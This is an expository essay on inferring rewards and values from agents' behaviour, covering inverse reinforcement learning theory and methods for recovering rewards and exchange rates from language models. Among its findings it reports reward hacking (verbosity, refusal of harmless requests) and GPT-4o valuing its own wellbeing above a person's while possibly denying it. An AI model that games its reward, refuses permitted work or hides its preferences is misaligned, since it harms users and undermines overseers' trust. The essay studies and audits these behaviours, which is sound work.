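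Changing the environment can show whether an agent is rewarded for the road it takes or the destination it reaches. If engineers swap the two destinations and retrain, an agent rewarded for taking the left road will still take it 80% of the time, while an agent rewarded at H will now take the right road 80% of the time. But this test works only if the reward is tied to the state and the action. It cannot distinguish an agent that receives 1.386 for arriving at H from one that receives 1.540 a step later for being there. Both favor H wherever it is placed, and no rearrangement of the roads will tell them apart, because the two rewards differ by potential shaping. Changing the discount factor does distinguish them. At 0.5, the agent rewarded on arrival still picks H 80% of the time, while the other picks it only 68% of the time.

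### Several experts and variables nobody controls

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "sufficiently different" into a condition that an analyst can check. Two observed agents (called experts in the literature) and $n$ states give $2n$ unknown values, one per state for each expert, and each state-action pair supplies a linear equation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this system has rank $2n - 1$. The method extends to any number of experts.

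When the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition means that no function of the state, apart from constants, can have the same expected next value whatever the agent does. The fork fails this test because the agent is away from the fork at the next step whichever road it takes. Adding 1 to the reward at both H and L therefore changes neither expert's behaviour. The two policies determine how much better H is than L, but not how good either is compared with the fork.

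Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if any part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market, evolves independently of the agent's actions. For example, a bonus for every sunny day wouldn't change the agent's choices, because the agent can't affect the weather. This ambiguity does little harm to shadow prices, because the bonus adds the same amount to the value of having fuel and of not having it, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

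An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the exact reward either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts will produce an optimal policy in a third environment. Two rewards can assign different values to a state and still make the same action optimal there.

### Assumptions that choose among rewards

An analyst with a single agent can narrow the set by assuming something about the reward, commonly that it depends on the state and not on the action. At the fork, this makes the two roads equally rewarding, so H must be worth 1.540 more than L. Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert then identifies the reward under the same condition as two experts with different discount factors, if an action-independent reward exists.

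A reward that ignores actions and still explains the behaviour may not exist for a given policy, and the behaviour can show this. The seller accepts an offer of 0.5 and refuses one of 0.3 for the same unit on the same day. If its reward ignored its actions, only tomorrow's position could make selling better or worse than waiting, and tomorrow's position doesn't depend on today's price. Such a reward therefore can't explain why the seller accepts one offer and refuses the other.

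The analyst can also assume that the reward stays the same over time while the agent approaches a known end. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption can identify the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state and its actions have varied enough effects. The final step helps most because there is no further future to confuse with the present reward, but the analyst must know what the final state is worth. The accountant's version of the seller's reward uses the same rule every day and writes off unsold stock at the end, so only someone who knows that leftover units cost nothing can rule it out.

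A known numeraire can also determine how the original 1.386 divides between the road and the destination. If the analyst knows that the left road originally earned 0.5 more than the right, then H must be worth 0.985 more than L. Varying the reward for the left road, by contrast, would identify only the temperature.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change during a run and look for the one that fits the policy with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends a stretch of constant reward for as long as some constant reward fits the policy, then starts a new stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

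A related method of theirs searches for a reward that uses as few features as possible. They learned such a reward in a small grid and used it to compute new policies for two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that trap the agent. Both policies came close to those computed from the true reward. In the grid with barriers, policies computed from two older methods' rewards matched the correct behaviour less well than the policy from the original grid did.

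These results show that simplicity is a useful guide when the true reward is simple, as it was in the tests. But preferring simple rewards can't establish that an agent's reward is simple. The basic ambiguity, as Shehab and colleagues describe it, is that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

### How much data the inference needs

The argument so far assumes exact knowledge of the policy. Someone who can only watch the agent has to estimate the policy, which can take a very large number of observed runs. In one experiment, Shehab and colleagues used a grid of 25 cells, runs of 50 steps and a reward that changed five times. The algorithm found every change when it was given the exact policy, but it needed eight million runs to find them all from observation. It found an average of 3.5 changes with one million runs and 1.1 with 200,000.

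*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled or fuel used, and that different weights always produce different behaviour. Under these assumptions, the squared error in the inferred weights is inversely proportional to the number of observed runs, so a hundred times as many runs reduces the typical error tenfold. The paper proves that no method can do substantially better in environments without randomness. Its measure of error mostly discounts mistakes that hardly affect behaviour, so the inferred weight of a feature that rarely influences the agent's choices could still be badly wrong. The paper contains no experiments.

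In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) don't assume known features. Of all the rewards that fit the policy, they choose the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the agent visits. At the fork, this rule gives the left road 0.766 more reward than the right and makes H worth 0.689 more than L.

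When the policy belongs to a family with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observed steps. If the only assumption is that action values vary smoothly with the state, the error can fall much more slowly. With ten state variables and modest smoothness, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data.

Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity. More data would bring the estimate closer to 0.766 and 0.689, but the agent's behaviour would remain just as consistent with 1.386 and 0. The rule could still be useful for comparing agents by a common standard, as long as nobody treats the 0.689 as a finding about H.

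### The objection from irrationality

All of this assumes that the analyst knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward $R$ paired with a planner $p$, the process that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the policy $p(R)$.

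For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore its input and always produce the observed policy. Three pairs fit every policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else
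- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

More generally, if a planner and a reward fit a policy, then so do the opposite planner and the negated reward. A seller that holds out for the best price may want revenue and be good at getting it, or it may want to lose money and reliably pick the worst action for doing so. Both explanations fit every sale it makes, and they would also fit any sale it made in another market.

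Scientists usually dismiss the second kind of account as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler accounts doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can build the three pairs above from the policy, so they are nearly as simple as any pair can be. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases needs a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens a pair's program.

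One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and agree that the realistic account would be the shortest in some contrived languages. Their claim is about reasonable languages, which have no settled definition, so this part of the argument is not a full proof.

A different reply is that accounts with identical predictions are equally good for prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the two authors, makes this point about scientific theories. If two theories agree on all possible data, no evidence can change their relative probability, and it makes no difference which one a forecaster uses. This reply is adequate for forecasting the seller's next sale but not for deciding how to help the seller, which means raising its revenue under one account and lowering it under the other.

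In practice, researchers make assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann list earlier studies that inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short planning horizons or a changing rate of impatience. They don't object to this, but argue that such assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself.

The mistaken seller and the impatient seller both accept 0.3 with two days left. If they are told that tomorrow's price will be exactly 0.5, and believe it, the mistaken seller should hold out for 0.5, while the impatient one, who counts tomorrow's income at 60%, should still accept 0.3. But a patient seller who expects 40% less than any announced price would also accept 0.3, so this test identifies impatience only if the analyst assumes that the sellers believe the announcement.

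### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Most analysts worry more about a slightly wrong model of how the agent chooses actions than about an agent that wants the opposite of what it pursues. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate, who also wrote *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), study how much of this error an inference can tolerate. They note that researchers usually assume either that the agent is optimal, that it follows a softmax over action values, or that it maximises reward plus entropy. For a wide class of such models, they characterise exactly which departures still leave the inferred reward close to the true one, focusing on wrong parameters and small errors in the observed policy.

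Assuming the wrong value causes much more error for some parameters than for others. If the true temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every reward that fits the policy is half its proper size, but all comparisons between rewards are unaffected.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the inferred ranking of two rewards. Suppose an agent with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 three steps later. The later reward is worth 0.375 after discounting, so the log-odds of taking the immediate one are 0.625. An analyst who knows that the immediate reward is 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, will estimate the later reward at 0.51, about half the immediate reward, when it is actually three times as large.

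Small errors in the policy matter most when the agent almost always does the same thing. If the fork agent's true frequency is 79% rather than 80%, the inferred gap falls only from 1.386 to 1.325. If it is 99.9% rather than 99.99%, the gap falls from 9.2 to 6.9. Well-trained agents often have probabilities this extreme, and whether an action has a probability of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand can depend on when training stopped.

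### What is different about trained agents

A trained agent is easier to study than a person in that an analyst with access to its network can put it in any state, however rare, and read off its action probabilities. In the grid of Shehab and colleagues, this access would replace eight million observed runs. But it establishes only the first premise of the argument about $v$, and the worth of states remains undetermined even when all three premises hold.

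The analyst also knows how the agent was trained. Training made actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected, so it would be odd if it produced an agent that tries to minimise reward and always fails. This is still an assumption about the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann require, but evidence other than the agent's behaviour supports it. Knowing how the agent was trained helps less with subtler questions, such as whether the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin or the wall.

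Engineers can also test the agent in altered environments, but the result depends on whether they retrain it. If they retrain it successfully, the new policy is optimal for its new setting and the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies. But the reward they recover is then the training reward, which they already had. If the original agent had learned to pursue something else, the original and retrained agents may have no reward in common.

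Retraining with a third discount factor can test whether a single reward explains all the agents. At the fork, the first two discount factors imply an extra reward of 0.739 for the left road, so an agent retrained with a discount factor of 0 should go to H 68% of the time. If it goes there 90% of the time, no single reward explains all three agents.

If the analyst instead runs the original agent unchanged, the behaviour does come from that agent, but it may not be optimal for any sensible reward in the new setting. Suppose someone secretly swaps the destinations at the fork. The agent will still take the left road 80% of the time, whether it learned to do so because of the road itself or because of H. Since the agent does not know about the swap, its choice is not evidence that it values the road.

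Altered environments are more informative when the agent can see the change and has trained on many similar environments. Brown and Young's maze agents were used to unfamiliar layouts, and confusion alone does not easily explain why they chose so consistently between objects.

Even consistent behaviour doesn't always identify the reward an agent is pursuing. The keys-and-chests agent chased the on-screen icons of keys it already held. Its reward could be for keys, with the agent mistaking the icons for them, or for anything that looks like a key. If it always makes this mistake, both explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible maze. Choosing between them requires looking inside the network or deciding in advance what counts as a mistake.

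## Values recovered from language models

A policy alone doesn't show how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. Language models avoid part of this problem because an analyst can treat a whole response as a single action that ends the task, which leaves no later state to value. Developers also usually keep a copy of the model from before its final training, which shows how it behaved without the reward. By comparing the probabilities the two models give to ordinary responses, an analyst can work out how much more reward one response earned than another. Other researchers instead ask the model to choose between outcomes, and they calculate exchange rates from its answers.

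### A reward from two sets of probabilities

Developers often finish a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model, a network that scores responses, on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to raise its score. Strange text can score well by accident, so they subtract a penalty for departing from the baseline, which is the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

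$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y$ runs over all possible responses, $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average log-ratio in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

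With this definition, the quantity to maximise equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. Solving its definition for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Suppose the baseline answers a question plainly 90% of the time and with a hedge 10% of the time. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives each answer half the time. The log-ratio is −0.588 for the plain answer and 1.609 for the hedged one, so the hedged answer earned 0.1 × 2.197 = 0.22 more reward. An analyst who ignored the baseline and read the trained model's equal frequencies as a softmax over rewards would wrongly conclude that the two answers earned the same reward.

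The formula leaves $\beta \ln Z(x)$ unknown, so the rewards could be 0 and 0.22, or 5 and 5.22. That term is the highest value the penalised objective can reach on the prompt, which makes it the value of being in the state the prompt describes. In the general case, too, a policy does not determine the value of a state.

This limits which shadow prices an analyst can recover. The formula can give the value of a hedge, because a hedge is part of the response. It can't give the value of an extra page of background documents, because the page is part of the prompt. The page's value is the difference between two prompts' constants, which can't be computed from the probabilities. If $\beta$ is unknown, even the value of a hedge can be recovered only up to an unknown scale factor.

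The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. If the engineers had stopped when the model hedged 30% of the time, the same calculation would have given 0.135 instead of 0.22. The formula measures only what this stage of training changed. If the baseline was already polite and the reward ignored politeness, the trained model would stay polite, but the log-ratio would give politeness no value.

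### Telling two models apart

The log-ratio scores each response but doesn't show which qualities of the response determine the score. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to estimate the reward so that they can analyze the network's components. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, needs only samples from the two models.

For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the baseline. The network gives each response a score $s_i$, and its training objective is to pick out the trained model's response, with probabilities

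$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Bayes' rule explains why this works. In the earlier example, if each model writes one response and one is hedged and the other plain, the probability of this pair is 0.5 × 0.9 if the trained model wrote the hedged one and 0.5 × 0.1 if it wrote the plain one. The odds that it wrote the hedged one are therefore nine to one, and their logarithm, 2.197, equals the difference between the two log-ratios. The sum $Z(x)$, which nobody could compute over all possible responses, cancels in that difference.

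The scores are therefore rewards divided by $\beta$. (Beigi and colleagues include $\beta$ in one equation and drop it in the next. Their correlations can't detect the difference, since a change of scale leaves a correlation unchanged.)

An earlier attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), fitted a linear reward to a model's internal representations. Its loss function penalised the reward more heavily for scoring toxic outputs above non-toxic ones, so the method assumed part of the preference it was meant to recover. The contrastive network is trained only on labels showing which model wrote each response.

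To check the method, Beigi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of five known reward models and compared the reconstructed rewards with the true ones. They claim in the introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but the rank correlations they report range from 0.81 to 0.89, and only one of the five reaches 0.89. The reconstructed rewards ordered 84% to 88% of response pairs correctly.

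They then trained new models from the baseline on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the original's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In a comparison of methods, the retrained model scored 4.41 on the true reward, against 2.15 for the baseline and 4.55 for the original, recovering about 94% of the original's gain over the baseline.

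Retraining is a good way to test whether a reward explains the behaviour, but it only weakly tests whether the reward is the right one, because adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards would produce the same model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came even closer, with a score of 4.52. Here it treated the original model's responses as preferred to the baseline's and learned no separate reward network.

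Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can produce the same policy, and say they need only one that faithfully explains the change from the baseline. They prove that their procedure identifies the reward up to one constant per prompt, so the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are unique. The proof assumes that the trained model has exactly the form of $\pi^*$, with $\beta$ set to 1.

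### A price list for features of a response

The last layer of the reward network is linear, which makes its score easy to split. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward network's internal activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. The score then becomes

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $\omega_i$ is a fixed weight. Each weight is a price per unit of the feature, although the unit is whatever scale the autoencoder settled on. The product $\omega_i f_i$ is easier to interpret, because it is the feature's contribution to the score of a particular response.

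The researchers used these contributions to look for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers. They flagged features whose average contribution in known examples of hacked responses was more than two standard deviations above normal. In a model that had learned to write too much, they flagged 22 features. Based on GPT-4o's labels, eight of these were for verbose elaboration and six for restatement. In a model that refused too readily, they flagged 19, including features for set phrases used to refuse and hedge.

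Labels like these can be wrong. Better evidence comes from training the over-cautious model on a reward that penalised the flagged features, which cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and raised its refusals of harmful ones from 89.8% to 91.2%. At least some of the flagged features therefore mattered to the behaviour, though this doesn't confirm the weight of any single feature. The method also needs 100 to 500 examples of the fault in advance, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, so it is better at explaining known faults than at finding unexpected ones.

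### Does every language model contain a reward?

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that the logits of any language model already contain a usable reward, with no need for a baseline. Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) cover this idea in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

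*LC-ERD* (2026) outlines a proof of the underlying identity. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next token of human text. If the text came from an expert who maximised reward plus an entropy bonus, the same training objective also fits the expert's action values. The logits can then serve as those values. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the reward for writing token $a$ in context $s$ is

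$$r(s,a) = \ell(s,a) - \ln \sum_{a'} e^{\ell(s',a')}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit and $s'$ is the context with $a$ added.

The logits are one set of action values that fits the text, but potential shaping gives others that fit equally well. A second network could give the same probabilities everywhere but have logits 5 higher for every token that could follow "yes". Its reward for writing "yes" would be 5 lower, and its reward for the next token would be 5 higher.

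Those shifts cancel over a complete response, leaving the logarithm of the response's probability plus a constant for the prompt. The recovered reward therefore ranks complete responses to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them. An agent trained to maximise it without an entropy bonus would produce the most predictable text it could. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this fault in such rewards a "triviality bias" and addresses it by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one, which brings back a second set of probabilities.

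A reward like this may still be useful for training, because likely text is often good text. But as a description of what a model values, it adds little beyond which text the model is likely to write.

### The dispute over implicit reward models

With a baseline, the log-ratio can be a much better reward, but it may depend more on wording than on meaning. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and the explicit reward is a score that an added linear layer computes from the model's internal representation of the response. Both were trained on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the same loss function.

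In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

Chance accuracy on the paraphrases is 50%, so training had pushed their rewards in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues trace this to competition between tokens. When two words are both likely in the same place, raising the probability of one tends to lower the other's. Training a model to say "yes" can therefore make it less likely to say "sure", and the log-ratio then scores "sure" as a bad answer. The explicit reward doesn't have this problem because it gives similar scores to responses with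 similar representations.

The weakness is specific to changes in wording. When the researchers trained on general conversation and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well as the explicit ones or better. They also ruled out the explanation that implicit rewards do worse because the same model must learn both to write good answers and to recognise them. In a puzzle about routes through a graph, the implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, although the model could not produce any.

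The log-ratio can still describe the model well, even though these results count against using it as a stand-in for human judgement. If training made the model less likely to write "sure", a low score for "sure" is accurate. A separate network might give "sure" a high score because it means the same as "yes". An auditor could then conclude that the model values agreement when it had only learned to favour certain words. The smoothing that makes the explicit reward generalise well could therefore make it misleading about what the model learned.

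Comparing the contrastive network with the log-ratio could therefore be more informative than choosing between them. Where they give conflicting results for a paraphrase, the model's behaviour has probably not followed the concept that the network found. Neither method is fully stable, though. The explicit rewards that Razin and colleagues tested also lost some accuracy on paraphrased conversations, and Pan and colleagues observe that small changes of wording can produce text outside any reward model's training data.

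### Exchange rates from stated choices

The probabilities of a model's ordinary responses reveal little about how it would trade money against lives, because few conversations involve that choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models directly. Each question described two states of the world, and the model was instructed to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and asked it with the options in both orders.

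They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This plays the same role as the softmax, but lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Across 23 models and 500 outcomes, the utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models, and the largest models chose in circles (A over B, B over C and C over A) in less than 1% of sampled triples.

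To get exchange rates, the researchers varied the quantity $N$ of each good and fitted a curve,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. Solving for the quantity of $X$ that matches $N_Y$ units of $Y$ gives

$$N_X = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a_X}\; N_Y^{\,a_Y/a_X}$$

The rate is constant only if the two slopes are equal. Let $N$ books have utility $\ln N$. Suppose $N$ bicycles have utility $\ln N + 2.303$ in one case and $0.5 \ln N + 2.303$, with half the slope, in another.

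| Bicycles | Books of equal utility, same slope | Books per bicycle | Books of equal utility, half the slope | Books per bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

In the second case, a value of ten books per bicycle is correct for one bicycle but wrong by a factor of 100 for ten thousand bicycles.

Even a constant exchange rate does not measure marginal value. With equal slopes, going from 100 bicycles to 101 adds $\ln 1.01$, or about 0.01, and so does going from 100 books to 101. The tenfold rate comes entirely from the constants $b$, which cancel when the value of 100 units is subtracted from the value of 101.

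### Lives in different countries

In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Using the same method, the researchers also inferred that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

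The difference in utility behind a tenfold exchange rate depends on how much the model responds to quantity. If the slope $a$ is 1, a tenfold rate requires a gap of 2.3 between the constants, but if the slope is 0.1, the gap need only be 0.23. Mazeika and colleagues discarded curves whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05, which still allows a typical error of 0.22 at each quantity. Fitting several quantities at once reduces the effect of such errors, but if a model nearly ignores quantity, a large exchange rate could still come from a small difference in utility.

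The models' answers were least consistent when the choice was close. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often picked "A" regardless of which outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference, and they show that averaging makes the utilities fit better. But the same pattern could arise if a habit of picking one letter overrode a weak preference. This matters for exchange rates because they depend on exactly where preference gives way to indifference.

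### Sensitivity to wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But a correlation across many outcomes mostly reflects large differences in utility, such as that between receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth, so it can stay high even if the small differences between countries change.

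Their framing test changed the question, for example from asking which option the model prefers to asking which it would select. Other researchers have described the outcomes differently and found much larger effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models from several families chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one version of a scenario and 68.8% of responses to a logically equivalent one.

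Newer models show the effect too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on risky decisions described in terms of either gains or losses. All seven gave different advice depending on the description. Rewriting the fixed templates as natural conversation left the average shift in advice unchanged, so a quirk of the templates doesn't explain it.

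*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of moral dilemmas and found that changing the prompt moved some answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. It argues that no version of a prompt gives privileged access to the model's real view.

None of these three experiments measured exchange rates between countries, but they suggest testing the tenfold rate by describing the same outcomes once as lives saved and once as deaths. If the rate stayed about the same, it would look much more like a preference between countries. If it changed greatly, it would depend on the wording of the question as much as on the model.

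### Kindness against candour

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much weight language models give to telling people the truth and to making them feel good. It uses a cognitive model that psychologists built to explain polite speech in people. In each scenario, someone who has made something, such as a cake, asks a speaker for an opinion on it. The speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

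The psychological model treats each choice as a softmax over a weighted sum of three utilities:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the log probability that the listener infers the true rating. The social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of stars the listener will think the speaker gave. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the speaker conveys a chosen balance between honesty and kindness.

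The ratio of the first two weights is the speaker's exchange rate between information and kindness. Suppose a cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. With "not amazing", the probability falls to 0.3 and the expected rating rises to 2.2 stars. A speaker who chooses "not amazing" therefore gives up $\ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98$ nats of information to raise the expected rating by one star. Ignoring the weight on presentation, a speaker with equal weights on information and kindness is almost indifferent between the two answers, while one with twice as much weight on information says "terrible".

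Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering presented themselves as more concerned with information than versions that didn't. Instructing a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instruction shifts people's. The measured trade-off therefore depends on both the model and its instructions.

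The researchers also followed two open models through preference training, using two sets of feedback and two algorithms. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model affected the final weights more than the feedback or the algorithm did. This is further evidence that much of what a model values can come from before its last stage of training.

The weights are easy to interpret because the analyst decides in advance what they can represent. A model that picked "not amazing" only because the phrase is common in reviews would still receive a weight for kindness. On held-out data, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, so they capture some of the models' behavior, but random weights are a weak baseline. Murthy and colleagues accept that the psychological model's goals may not be the best ones for describing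 language models.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

An exchange rate inferred from forced choices is a price only in a limited sense, because the model merely chose one letter over another. It gave up nothing, and no lives depended on its answer. Training may have taught it to answer questions about values without teaching it to act on those answers elsewhere.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence of a connection. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether each answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose it 36.6% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over from one form of question to another, but the question about the fire is hypothetical, as were the questions about lives.

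*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether a model does better work when the reward is an outcome it ranks highly. It gives the model a task, such as translating a text or writing a report on a technical incident, and tells it that a sponsor will fund a stated outcome if judges choose its entry over others. A model that wanted the outcomes it ranks highly would have a reason to write better when one of them was offered. The paper reports what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap".

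This gap is a serious problem for reading fitted utilities as goals, but it has more than one possible explanation. The model may already write as well as it can, which would leave it unable to do better for outcomes it prefers. The experiment addresses this with a separate comparison that urges the model to make a maximum effort, which shows whether its work can improve. The instructions for the incident report also tell the model to focus solely on the analysis, and a model that follows them will disregard the sponsor however strongly it prefers the outcome.

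The experiment also lacks a numeraire, because nobody knows whether, or how much, a model disvalues extra effort. A closer equivalent of the seller's test would offer an agent an outcome it claims to prefer in exchange for points it was trained to earn, and raise the number of points until it refused. Until someone measures the country rates this way, they are best treated as facts about how GPT-4o answers a certain kind of question. Those answers still matter when the model's task is to give them, as when an aid agency asks it to rank the agency's options.
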